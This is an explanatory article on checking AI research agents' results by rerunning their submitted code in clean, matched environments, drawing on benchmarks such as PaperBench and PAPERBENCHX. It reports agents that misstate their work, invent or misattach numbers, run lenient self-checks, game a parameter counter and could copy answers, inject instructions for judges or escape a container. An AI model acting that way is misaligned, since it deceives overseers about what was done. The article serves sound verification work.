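# Verifying results reported by AI agents by rerunning their code in fresh environments

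## What does it mean to verify an agent's result by rerunning its code?

To verify a computational result by rerunning it, someone other than the author runs the code again on the same data and compares the new numbers with the reported ones. Scientists have checked one another's work this way for decades. Much of the code now comes from AI agents, which write experiments, run them and report the numbers, sometimes without a person looking at any of the steps. To check an agent's result, someone runs only the files it handed over, from scratch, on a clean machine set up like the one the agent used.

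A rerun executes the agent's finished scripts, without a language model unless the experiment itself calls one. If the agent instead did the research a second time, it would probably choose different experiments and get different numbers, and neither set could be used to confirm the other.

### What a research agent does and what it leaves behind

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as any system built on a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Some agents only propose ideas. Others carry out the whole process. They read the task, plan experiments, write and run scripts, read the error messages, fix the scripts, run them again, and eventually stop and write the report.

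An agent can work for hours before it reports a result. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open problems, each of which a scientist had proposed as a follow-up to their own paper. The median run lasted 2.9 hours for the fastest agent and 19.5 hours for the slowest. The median number of recorded steps ranged from 261 to 4,409, partly because the software around each model counts steps differently. Each agent finished by submitting a paper, the code behind it and the execution logs.

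An agent's *submission* is the code, data and instructions it hands over. Its *workspace* is the place where it did the work, which can differ considerably from the submission. Over hundreds of commands, an agent may install a package to get past an error, download a dataset into a hidden cache folder, or correct a file by hand. These changes stay on the machine, so the final script can work there and fail elsewhere, with nothing in the script to show it. *Scientist World* (2026) describes such a workspace as "the residue of a single successful run", in which, for example, the data exist only in a local cache or the method has become entangled with the code that scores it.

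Some agents keep much better records. The one in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) commits its plans before the experiments that use them, stores each claim with its evidence, and lists a hash of every file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes). It also supplies an *entry point*, a single script that regenerates all the reported numbers, tables and figures without any AI calls. *PaperBench* (2025) and *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), two tests of whether agents can reproduce published research, both require an entry point named reproduce.sh. The system in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) keeps failed and replaced runs instead of overwriting them, so a reader can follow the trial and error. Keeping such records is not yet normal practice. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but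 only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### The environment and its parts

The *environment* of a piece of code is everything around it that can affect what it does: the operating system, the installed libraries, the data it can reach, and the hardware. A good rerun needs an environment that is both fresh and equivalent to the agent's. A *fresh environment* is newly created and holds nothing left over from the agent's session, because a leftover file can hide the fact that the submission is incomplete. An *equivalent environment* matches the agent's in everything the result may legitimately depend on. Without that match, the rerun can fail for reasons unrelated to the result, as when a script that trains a model on a graphics processor (GPU) runs on a machine without one.

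A *dependency* is any library, system package or file that the code needs to run. A Python script that begins with "import numpy" depends on the numerical library NumPy. A dependency is *declared* if the submission lists it, which Python programmers usually do in a file called requirements.txt. *Version pinning* means declaring the exact version, such as "numpy==1.26.4" instead of "numpy", so that somebody who installs the library two years later gets the same version rather than the newest one.

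A *random seed* is the number a program uses to start its sequence of pseudo-random numbers. A training script that sets the seed to 42 will shuffle its data into the same order each time, if the rest of the software stays the same. Without a fixed seed, two runs of the same script can give slightly different results even if nobody tampered with either run.

A *container* is an isolated set of files and libraries that runs on the host machine's own kernel (the core of the operating system) and hardware. It starts from a stored template called an *image*, which contains software but not hardware, so the host must supply any GPU the code needs. In *PaperBench*, each agent worked in a container with the Ubuntu 24.04 version of Linux and access to a single A10 GPU. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, built an image with Debian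 Linux, Python and three versions of the statistics language R, then started a fresh container from it for each set of research files they tested. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer, including the kernel. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, a test of agents' ability to reproduce published results, gave every task its own virtual machine and ran hundreds of them in parallel.

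The last step is to compare the agent's results with those from the rerun. A *reported result* is a number, table, figure or conclusion that the agent states. A *regenerated output* is a file that the rerun produced, not one that came with the submission. The *tolerance* is how far apart the reported and regenerated numbers may be and still count as agreeing. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, 91.3% and 91.0% agree. A *hardware-dependent* result, such as a program's running time, changes with the machine.

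### Four ways to check a reported number

Suppose an agent reports that its image classifier labels 91.3% of the test images correctly. The easiest check is *record tracing*, which means looking for the number in the agent's logs and saved outputs without running anything. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that finding 91.3 somewhere in the files does not show which run produced it, because it may belong to another model, seed or split of the data. Their tracing program therefore also tests whether the text around a number points to the right source. Even then, tracing shows only that the records support the number, and the experiment may still be unsound.

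A *rerun* tests whether the submitted code and data actually produce 91.3%. It generates new evidence, so the check doesn't rely on the agent's logs. It also takes computing time, which can be considerable for a long training run. A bug in the code will normally still be there, so the rerun can produce the same wrong number.

*Reimplementation* avoids that problem because someone writes new code from the description of the method, without using the original code, and compares the results. This tests whether the method as described leads to the result, regardless of who writes the program. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this for 48 social science papers. Agreement between two independent programs is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of one program. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the fault may be in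 the original code, the new code, or an incomplete description of the method.

The fourth way is to *check the output object directly*, regardless of how it was produced. This works when a short program can test the result. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent built around problems of this kind. In one problem, the agent looked for a large set of 16-bit words in which no two words can become the same after each loses two bits. It found a set of 223 words, matching the public record. To check the set, a program goes through all 24,753 pairs and confirms that no pair shares a common subsequence of 14 bits or more. An agent that had never seen the original verifier wrote its own checker from the problem statement and also found the set valid.

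Several of Ganesan's new results are of this kind. One is a quantum circuit that uses 44 two-qubit gates in six layers to prepare a particular state of an error-correcting code; the best published circuits had 44 gates in eight layers or 45 in seven. Simulating the circuit shows whether it prepares the right state. Another result writes a quantum state as an exact sum of ten simpler ones, where the previous bound was twelve, and anyone can check it by adding up the ten terms. For every published result, Ganesan deposited the solution object and its verifier so that others can check it without the agent system. This is especially important because, as Ganesan notes, rerunning an agent session will produce different proposals.

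Even a direct check can give the wrong result if the checker is flawed. One task asked for the smallest transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. After a legitimate solution with five parameters, a later run lowered the count to one by turning four weights into constants in the Python code, which the counting program did not count. Stricter counting brought the figure back to five.

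The bigger limitation is that a large share of results in machine learning describe what happens when certain code runs, and checking them requires running it. If the agent hands over the trained image classifier, anyone can run it on the test images and count the correct labels. But the claim in the paper is more likely to be that a new training method beats an old one, and no property of a single trained model can settle that. Ganesan faced the same limitation in a task about designing a better small language model. Gains were supposed to come from the design or the training recipe, so the scoring program had to do a rerun, retraining every candidate from its code on a billion tokens of text.

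### Reproducing, reimplementing and replicating

"Reproduce" and "replicate" have no fixed meaning across the sciences, and people use them interchangeably. In *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, Dreber and Johannesson (2023) distinguish the two by the data used. Reproducibility is whether a result can be obtained again from the same data, and replicability is whether it holds in new data. They divide these into five types, and Kohler and colleagues adopt the framework for work with AI agents.

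| Type | Data | Code or analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Computational reproducibility | Same | The original authors' code |
| Recreate reproducibility | Same data set, or the same raw data or source | The original code, the prepared data set or both are missing, and the checker rebuilds them from the paper |
| Robustness reproducibility | Same | Other plausible analytical choices |
| Direct replicability | New | Same research design and analysis |
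| Conceptual replicability | New | A different design or analysis for the same hypothesis |

A rerun belongs in the first row and reimplementation in the second. The questions further down the table are more interesting to science but harder to answer. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports how often analysts could reproduce claims from published papers. They counted a claim as at least approximately reproduced if the statistics came within 15% of the originals, and p-values within 0.05. About 88% of the papers passed when the analysts had both code and data, about 73% when they had the data but had to write new code, and about 38% when they also had to rebuild the dataset from its sources. Some of this gap may arise because researchers who share their code are also more careful with it. But the missing code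 probably contributes too, because the more a checker has to reconstruct, the more ways the new analysis can differ from the original.

Rerunning the same code on the same data, as in the first row, has often failed to reproduce the results of human research. Dreber and Johannesson recount a 1986 study by Dewald, Thursby and Anderson, who sought the code and data for 54 macroeconomics papers, obtained both for nine, and reproduced the results of two. Trisovic and colleagues ran more than 9,000 R files from a public research archive in a clean environment, and 74% stopped with an error. After an automatic clean-up of common mistakes, such as file paths that existed only on the author's computer, 56% still did. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) found 27,271 notebooks (documents that combine code, explanation and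 output) linked to biomedical papers. Of these, 15,817 were in Python and declared their dependencies in a standard file, and for 10,388 of those the declared dependencies would still install. Only 1,203 then ran without an error, and 879 gave the same results as the original, which is about 8% of the notebooks they ran. Most of the failures came from poorly documented dependencies, in notebooks that had presumably worked on their authors' own machines.

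## Why are the agent's own report and logs not enough?

Several studies have compared agents' reports with the files behind them and found that the two often disagree. Reading an agent's report and logs is far easier than rerunning its code, and would usually be enough if agents reported their work accurately.

### How often the report departs from the work

The most detailed evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who ran nine agents on 15 open problems. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check, which covers fabrication and unverifiable claims.

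The check is a rubric, a list of questions with fixed passing answers. An AI model drafted the questions for each problem, and domain scientists reviewed and edited them. One question is whether the paper reports every random seed or only the favourable ones. The rubric for a typical submission had about 18 questions. The agents should have been able to anticipate them all, because the task description stated the rules, including that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. The agents had no time limit and could review their work in up to five rounds.

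The judge was another AI agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, and it graded each submission four times. A submission passed a question if it passed in at least three of the four gradings, and it passed the check only if it passed every question.

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories, and one submission could fall into several. In 90 submissions, the paper did not match the code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68, the paper claimed work the agent had not done. The judge found only two submissions with hard-coded results, meaning numbers typed into a program and presented as computed.

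Many of the mismatches were small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who went back through all 540 judgements, give typical examples. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, another reported ten random seeds where the agent had run nine, and a third described a model term that the final simulation never applied. Someone who read only the paper would have had no reason to doubt these claims.

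The agents differed enormously, as these counts from Lee and colleagues show (each agent made 15 submissions):

| Agent's model | Passed the check | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict records | Claimed work not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
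| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Under this rule, one bad answer fails a whole paper, so some of the 114 might be nearly sound. Lee and colleagues also counted the submissions that passed at least 90% of the questions. With that threshold, GPT-6-Astra's count rose from 11 to 13, and the counts for GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rose to nine each. The other six agents still had none.

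The judge may also have favoured the agent it ranked first, because both run on the same model. Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of the scientists, but they asked the scientists about the quality of the papers, not whether the numbers matched the logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the submissions. It also rated the OpenAI agents' work the cleanest, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the whole ranking. But it passed 12 of the 30 submissions, while the original judge had passed six. The figure of 114 therefore depends on the judge, although even the more lenient one failed 18 of the 30.

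An older, similar figure comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. *MLR-Bench* tested the experiment stage on ten tasks with a single coding agent from a much weaker generation, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figure also combines made-up results with results that were invalid for other reasons, so it can't show whether fabrication has become rarer since. The more useful finding is that fabrication tended to follow a failed execution, when the code crashed and the agent wrote up results anyway.

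### Agents that check their own work

Most of these agents did check their work before submitting it. Lee and colleagues reviewed the session records of 64 submissions and found what they call lenient self-verification in 58. In these, the agent ran a limited check and took it as evidence that the whole task was complete.

A clear example comes from Claude Fable 5. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, 6 and 7, but the launch script included those families only at setting 7, which left out four planned runs. The agent then wrote a second script to check that every run had finished, and took the list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The second script reported "41/41" runs complete. The agent kept relying on that figure in later reviews, and the four missing experiments never ran.

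All 41 runs in this case and their logs were real. Rerunning the same launcher on a clean machine would presumably have produced 41 complete runs too. Someone has to compare the list of runs with the original plan to find the gap.

Other self-checks tested irrelevant properties. GLM-5.3 declared one submission finished after it passed all 21 of its checks, one of which was that the PDF had 11 pages. On another problem, the same model wrote in a project file that it had run all four of its reference configurations and compared them with the archived data. At the time, the first was still running and the other three had not started. The first run then missed its reference value by a wide margin.

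### Invented numbers and misplaced numbers

When nothing in the files supports a reported number, the agent may have made it up, or may have attached a real number to the wrong run, model or metric. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues sampled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and labelled them by hand. The annotator saw the text around each number and the three closest matches from the agent's files, and could also search the other files.

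Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the files only where they stood for something else, and six did not appear at all. After correcting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers appear in the files but stand for something else there.

In one paper, the agent reported an error of 0.045 for its method, but the value was a standard deviation from a different experiment. In another, the agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its method, but this was the fidelity of the baseline that the method was supposed to improve on. Some agents reported the result of a single seed as an average over three seeds.

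The split of 47 to six probably overstates how rare invention is. An agent's files can hold so many numbers that an invented one has a good chance of matching something by accident. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this chance for another purpose by raising the last decimal place of reported numbers by seven, turning 0.4583 into 0.4590, for example. About 88% of these wrong values still matched an entry in the agent's files. If all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented, the split could have been much the same. One of the 47 was a figure of 1.57 for the extra gates in a quantum circuit, and its only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. An agent seems unlikely to confuse the two. The fidelity of 0.9992 is a more convincing case of misplacement, because the matching entry was also a fidelity.

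The same abundance of numbers defeats the simplest kind of record tracing, which is to search the files for the reported value. In the labelled samples, such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. To judge whether a match is the right one, the tracing program of Alfaqeeh and colleagues takes the words around the number in the paper and the words that label the matching entry in the files, and calculates a score:

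score = (words in both) / √(words in either × words around the number)

In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry labelled half_chain_entropy_bits with a score of 0.38, above the threshold of 0.12. In another, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11. The program then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values and certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than all of them.

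The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of those to the right source. But it missed many traceable numbers. In the part of the sample held back for testing, 19 of the 31 numbers it failed to certify were traceable. A failed trace is therefore weak evidence that a number is wrong. A language model given the same evidence as the annotators recognised far more of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven.

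The same confusion can occur with a rerun. A rerun is unlikely to produce an invented number, but it will produce the baseline's 0.9992 again. Whoever compares the results has to check which run produced each number, or they will find 0.9992 in the new output and count it as a match.

### What record tracing does well

The judge in the study by Lee and colleagues used record tracing, answering the rubric's questions from the paper, the code and the logs. The researchers describe no step in which it ran the submitted experiments, and it would hardly have had time to run them. The agents spent 1,942.81 hours producing the 135 submissions, or more than 14 hours each, while grading took 62.95 hours, or about 28 minutes each.

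That ratio of about 31 to one is the main attraction of record tracing. A rerun would take less than the full 14 hours because it skips the agent's planning and failed attempts. But it would have to repeat the final experiments, and for six of the 15 problems the agents could use eight H200 GPUs. Tracing needs none of that hardware. Anyone who has the files can trace every submission, and can repeat the process with a different judge if the first seems unreliable.

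Tracing is also good at catching claims about work that never happened. If a paper describes ten seeds but the files contain results for only nine, a reader can see the problem without running any code. Some newer tests build on this. In *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the central claims of machine learning papers, the auditor grades evidence of execution rather than the agent's own report.

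Rerunning the finished code also can't show how the agent arrived at it. Lee and colleagues' judge flagged 23 submissions because the agent had used held-out test data while developing its method, and the final script may look the same whether or not that happened. A rerun can miss selective reporting too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount a 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI in which agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and barely mentioned the selection or left it out. Each winning run might well reproduce perfectly, but the evidence of the other runs was in the transcripts.

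### What logs cannot settle

Logs are weak evidence because the agent, or software it controls, usually wrote them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines this problem for companies that make claims about the agents they deploy, such as "a person approves every external email". Whether anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. A digital signature can show that nobody altered an entry afterwards, but not that the agent recorded everything that happened. To check that, the auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write, such as the mail server's list of deliveries.

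Under Zhao's rules, a single confirmed exception contradicts a claim, but supporting the claim requires evidence that the records cover every case. Research agents' logs are likewise better at disproving a claim than at confirming it. If a paper claims 400 rounds of training and the agent's own logs stop at 320, the paper is almost certainly wrong, since the agent had no obvious reason to forge a log that contradicts its claim. If the logs also show 400 rounds, they are weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the same agent produced both the paper and the logs.

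An agent can make its records misleading without meaning to deceive anyone. Lee and colleagues required the agents to write down their methods before running the main experiments. In one session, on a model of plasma waves, the agent noticed that the starting condition in its plan differed from the one in its script, and it seems to have changed the plan to match the script. A later reader could no longer tell from the files that the agent had departed from its original plan.

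Records can also be incomplete. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the judge found required files or records inadequate, including plans with timestamps, training logs for each seed, and lists of what the agent had tried. In one case, GLM-5.3 discovered that a loop had overwritten its calibration results for every seed but the last. In another, it chose to save full data for only one or two seeds. The session recordings have gaps too, because some of GLM-5.3's commands survive only as malformed requests, which show what the agent tried to run but not whether the commands ran.

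Outside a benchmark, a reader will often have less than this. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, at least 11 came with public code but neither seeds nor execution traces. The sample is small. The researchers screened 125 candidates, kept 35, and analyzed 26 in full, 24 of which were working systems. Two of the 24 predate language models, but excluding them does not change the pattern. Without traces, a reader who doubts a result has little to check it against and has to run the code.

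Even a complete and accurate log describes a run on a machine that nobody else has, sometimes with code that no longer exists. While working on a quantum computing problem, GLM-5.3 realised that an earlier validation had passed because it tested the old version of a calculation that the agent had since rewritten. The log of that validation was accurate, but it didn't show whether the new code worked. A log line may also come from a script that loaded a saved result instead of computing it.

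When a checker reruns the code on their own machine, they get a log that does not come from the agent's session. Zhao includes a rerun with pinned versions in the minimum evidence for a claim about an evaluation result. But the agent still wrote the code, which can print a misleading log on any machine, so someone also has to read the code.

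## How is a rerun in a fresh environment carried out?

Most steps in a rerun help the checker interpret its outcome. The checker needs to know that the new results came from this run rather than the agent's session, and that any failure came from the submission rather than the machine.

*PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in April 2025, introduced separate reruns of agents' work. Each agent receives one of 20 machine learning papers and writes code from scratch to reproduce its results. The evaluators then run that code on a fresh virtual machine. *PAPERBENCHX*, released in October 2026 by researchers at UniPat AI and Peking University, uses a stricter version called clean replay. It covers 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics, with tasks in ten scientific software environments. In one task, the agent must use Meep, a program that simulates light,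 to study how a layered grating resonates when its slots have different widths.

Both tests compare the regenerated results with a published paper. A checker can follow the same steps for an agent's own research, comparing the results with the agent's report instead.

### Freezing and cleaning the submission

The checker first makes a copy of the submission that the agent can no longer change, and records a hash of every file. Without the hashes, nobody can show later which version of the code produced which result. The agent may have left a background program running that is still writing to the folder. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can do the work of senior engineers, the evaluators stop any such programs before grading.

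Next, the checker deletes the results the agent already generated. Suppose the image classifier's 91.3% is saved in results.csv. If reproduce.sh crashes on its first line, that file will still be in the folder, and a careless checker could mistake it for the rerun's output. Many scripts also skip the computation if they find saved results, which saves time during development but would leave the reported result unchecked in a rerun.

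*PaperBench* warns agents that the evaluators will run "git clean -fd", a command that deletes files the agent has not committed to Git. The command normally spares files on the project's ignore list, which often includes output folders. An agent can also commit a results file, so the judge, an AI model, compares the paper's results only with result files that changed after reproduce.sh started. This check establishes only when a file was written, so a script could still pass it by copying an old table into a new file. The evaluators in *PAPERBENCHX* delete generated outputs before the run and exclude links to files outside the permitted folders, so a script has fewer old results to copy.

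Limiting the size of the submission also helps. *PaperBench* allows one gigabyte of committed files, to discourage agents from submitting heavy files such as trained models. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests that the UK's AI Security Institute helped to create, has its own version of *PaperBench*. According to Inspect Evals' *PaperBench Scoring Design*, this version leaves out every file larger than ten megabytes and lists what it left out. A script that needs a trained model then has to train it again or download it. The limit can also remove a dataset that the script legitimately needs, but the checker can see from the list why the run failed.

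### Fresh and equivalent

The easiest way to do a rerun is to run the script again in the agent's own container, as Inspect Evals originally did. The problem, according to the design document, is that the script might depend on packages the agent had installed system-wide, files outside the submission folder, or leftover environment variables (settings that programs read from the system). The new design therefore exports the submission and runs it elsewhere, with the aim of testing it on "a fresh machine with the same specs".

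The rerun needs an environment that is both fresh and equivalent to the agent's, and a machine can be one without the other. A copy of the agent's container is equivalent but not fresh, because it still contains any library that the agent installed but didn't declare. A good training script may crash on a randomly chosen laptop because the laptop, though fresh, isn't equivalent to the agent's machine.

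Some reruns use an environment that is only partly fresh. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), where agents write whole software projects from scratch, the evaluators start a new container from the image the agent began with and copy in the agent's entire workspace. This removes system-wide packages, environment variables and any other changes made outside the workspace, but keeps libraries the agent installed and files its programs built inside it. That may be acceptable for testing whether software works, but in checking a research result, old outputs could be mistaken for new ones.

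*AutoformBench* (2026), a test of agents that write mathematics in the proof language Lean, is much stricter. The evaluators build a new workspace from their own trusted copy and take only one file and one folder from the agent. An agent gains nothing by editing the list of permitted axioms, because the evaluators never use its version. Keeping only selected files is safer than deleting unwanted ones, since an agent can leave files in places that nobody thought to clean. The evaluators in *PAPERBENCHX* likewise refresh the task's container and restore only the submitted package.

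The table lists what a rerun machine should share with the agent's and what it should lack.

| Part of the environment | What must match | What must be absent |
|---|---|---|
| System software | The operating system, drivers and packages that the agent started with | Packages the agent installed but did not declare |
| Files | Input data that the task supplied | Old results, caches and anything else outside the submission |
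| Settings | Access keys that the task promised | Environment variables the agent set during its session |
| Hardware | The class of processor or GPU, the memory and the disk space | Programs still running from the session |
| Network | The access that the instructions announced | Routes to a published answer |
| Grading materials | Nothing | The rubric, reference results and tolerances |

Too little memory can invalidate a comparison. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran agent-written code changes that a benchmark had already accepted, using containers with eight gibibytes of memory each. The test programs for four tasks from one JavaScript project needed more, and even the benchmark's own correct solutions gave incomplete results. The researchers had to set aside the agents' work on those tasks because a failure would not have been evidence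 of a fault in the code.

Small differences in software may matter less. Ding and colleagues also reran 1,929 archived evaluations of a self-improving coding agent in rebuilt container images, and the majority verdict over three runs changed in only 16 cases (0.83%). However, those verdicts were pass or fail, and a measured accuracy or a simulated spectrum can change without causing a failure.

*PaperBench* runs the code again on the same version of Ubuntu and the same type of GPU, an A10, as in the agent's session. Four of the human attempts that OpenAI collected for comparison used a faster A100 because A10s were scarce, but the evaluators reran those on an A10 as well. An equivalent environment is harder to build for *PAPERBENCHX* because three of the 12 tasks that its developers released publicly need commercially licensed software, which outsiders would have to supply themselves.

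A checker should also confirm that the machine has the resources they requested. *PaperBench troubleshooting*, a page from the manual of an independent tool called ARI, describes what happens when a user requests a GPU on a shared computing cluster that isn't set up to assign GPUs. Earlier versions of ARI dropped the request and continued. The current version stops with an error by default, because its developers consider a 36-hour wait in the queue followed by a run on ordinary processors "the worst possible failure mode".

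### Running the entry point

Before the run, the checker hides anything the script could copy. The agent has stopped working, but its code could still read the expected results and print them. In *PAPERBENCHX*, the evaluators block access to the rubric and reference results and cut off outbound network connections. If they cannot confirm that the network is off, the check fails instead of continuing.

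The evaluators then run reproduce.sh without intervening. If someone corrects a file path or decides which script to run first, the rerun no longer tests only what the agent submitted. With a single entry point, nobody has to choose the order of the scripts, and a fixed convention can also settle it. For example, Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven AI models write complete data analysis projects. A separate program ran each project's scripts in filename order and then produced the paper from its source file.

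The run needs a time limit, or a script that hangs will occupy the machine forever. *PaperBench* told agents that reproduce.sh could run for up to seven days, but its own experiments used a limit of 12 hours. The shorter limit made no difference because every script finished within it, in 5.5 minutes on average. Few scripts that short can have repeated the main experiments of a machine learning paper, and the best agent in *PaperBench*'s main experiment scored only 21%. More capable agents would presumably write scripts that take longer.

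*PAPERBENCHX* limits the computing resources and time for each task. The grating simulation gets up to eight processor cores, 32 gibibytes of memory and six hours for the replay and its review. One task on radio-frequency surfaces gets up to 32 cores, 128 gibibytes and 73 hours. The actual runs may be much shorter. The limits keep the comparison fair, since a submission that needs far more computing power than the agent had is unlikely to be the code that produced the reported result.

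The checker's own software records how long the script runs and its exit status, the number a program returns when it stops, which is zero for success and another number for an error. This record has to come from outside the agent's code, because that code can print "all experiments completed" even if some of them failed.

A shell script can return an exit status of zero even if one of its commands failed, because it normally returns the status of its last command. *PaperBench* gives agents a toy example that counts the letter r in "strawberry". The script runs a counting program and then prints a message that it has saved the count, so if the program crashed, the script would still print the message and return zero. The checker therefore needs to look at the outputs as well. In Alexander's study, the scripts that download and clean the data pass only if they end without an error and write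 at least one data file.

### Freezing and grading the new outputs

In *PaperBench*, the rerun adds the files that the script generates to the submission folder, along with reproduce.log, which holds the script's printed output. OpenAI calls the result the "executed submission". The judge grades this version and is shown different files for different types of criterion. Because the rerun happens separately from the agent's session, the judge can distinguish regenerated outputs from results that the agent typed in by hand.

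The evaluators in *PAPERBENCHX* also make the regenerated files read-only, so that nothing can change them during grading and another grader can later examine the same evidence. Graders must base every conclusion on these files. If the agent claims that a simulation converged, the files must include a convergence record. If it reports a resonance, they must include the raw output and the analysis that turns it into the reported value. The agent's report may help the grader find the evidence, but it cannot replace a missing file.

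Programs check whatever they can test directly, such as units, file formats and whether a number lies within the tolerance. An AI model judges the rest. The text it reads comes from the agent's code and could contain instructions aimed at the judge. *PAPERBENCHX* includes such instructions in the tests of its grading software. *sudo L7* takes the final grade from the grader's own output, because an agent might have changed a grade stored in an ordinary file.

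The files produced by a rerun can differ from the originals. *MindForge* (2026), a project to train small coding models, has an agent write a script that builds two programs, then runs the script again in a new environment. The developers record the hashes of the original and rebuilt programs, but the hashes can differ as long as the rebuilt programs pass the same checks. A result file may also contain a date or running time that changes with each run. This changes the file's hash even if the results are the same, so the checker has to compare the numerical results instead.

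### Testing the procedure with a known-good workflow

A script can fail on the new machine because of a fault in the checker's own software. *PaperBench troubleshooting* describes an example in which some agents had put their project one folder too deep. ARI moved reproduce.sh up to the expected location but left the other source files behind, so the script could not find them. Every criterion that depended on running the code scored zero, even though the submissions themselves might have worked.

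A *control run* can reveal such faults before they affect an agent. For each task in *PAPERBENCHX*, an expert writes a private workflow that reproduces the target result and runs it once to show that the task is possible. The developers then replay the workflow the same way as the agents' submissions, in a clean copy of the final container with the final resource limits. This second run is necessary because the first could have relied on a file or setting the expert forgot about. If it succeeds, the machine has the required software, the time limit is long enough, and the grading program can read the outputs, so a later failure is much more likely to be the agent's fault.

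The developers also grade partly successful and invalid workflows, because a test that accepts everything would also pass the first control. They corrupt a single input or figure and check that only the criteria that depend on it lose credit. If a task fails any of these checks, they repair it and repeat the steps that the repair affects. Building and validating the tasks took more than 1,000 hours of expert work, or about ten hours per task.

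A negative control that takes less work is to submit nothing. Before grading any agents, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a test for small coding agents, ran each task once with the correct solution and once with no solution. The correct solution passed on all 580 tasks. The empty submission also passed on one task, which was removed. The paper notes that these controls test the grader, not the environment in which the agent works. If the agent's machine had a different version of Python, for example, both controls could still give the expected results.

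A single control run may also succeed by luck. Ding and colleagues ran both the correct and the empty solution three times and accepted a task only if all six runs came out as expected. In a follow-up on 63 more tasks, one correct solution failed one of its three runs even under normal conditions. Under the rules they had set in advance, this made the whole follow-up inconclusive.

An agent's original research has no expert workflow to use as a control, so the checker can run a published experiment of the same kind with a known result, such as a standard image classifier on the same GPU. This would expose a broken driver or a missing data drive, but not a problem with a library that only the agent's code uses.

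The agent can also test its own script before submitting it. *PaperBench* gave agents access to Docker, the most common container software, so that they could try reproduce.sh in a new container. The UK version of *PaperBench* leaves out Docker access because OpenAI's setup also lets an agent send commands to the host machine and so escape its container.

### Network access

*PaperBench* leaves the network on during the rerun. Its example script starts by downloading Python, and the evaluators provide access keys for paid AI services in case an experiment calls a language model. Alexander also allows network access because the projects download their own data. But the outcome then depends on other people's servers, where a dataset may have changed or disappeared since the agent used it. The script can also use an open network to fetch an answer. Ding and colleagues cite a report of coding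 agents that used a package server to retrieve code from GitHub, where many projects publish their source code. An original result may have no published answer, but the script could still download a finished model that the agent had uploaded earlier.

Cutting the network removes these problems if the machine already has everything the script needs. *PAPERBENCHX* can meet this condition because its developers prepare an environment for each task. Without such preparation, cutting the network can cause false failures. When Ding and colleagues turned it off, one Go programming task became impossible because its correct solution had to download packages. In the tasks that remained valid, 59 accepted Go solutions might have been affected, but all of them still passed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since 59 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%.

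A control run can miss this problem because its success only shows that the machine has what the control itself needs. In another experiment, the researchers gave the offline machine only the packages that the correct solution needed. The correct solution passed on all 11 tasks, but six of 15 solutions by agents failed, although the benchmark had accepted them. All six passed once the machine had the packages they used. The researchers had chosen these tasks because trouble seemed likely, so six in 15 is not a typical rate.

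Agents doing original research choose their own libraries, so this could happen often. A reasonable compromise is to split the rerun into two stages. The script first installs its declared dependencies and downloads its data with the network on, while the checker records what it downloads. The checker then cuts the connection and runs the experiment. Another option, which Ding and colleagues report from a different coding benchmark, is to block sites that host source code but allow services that supply packages.

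### Crashes and second attempts

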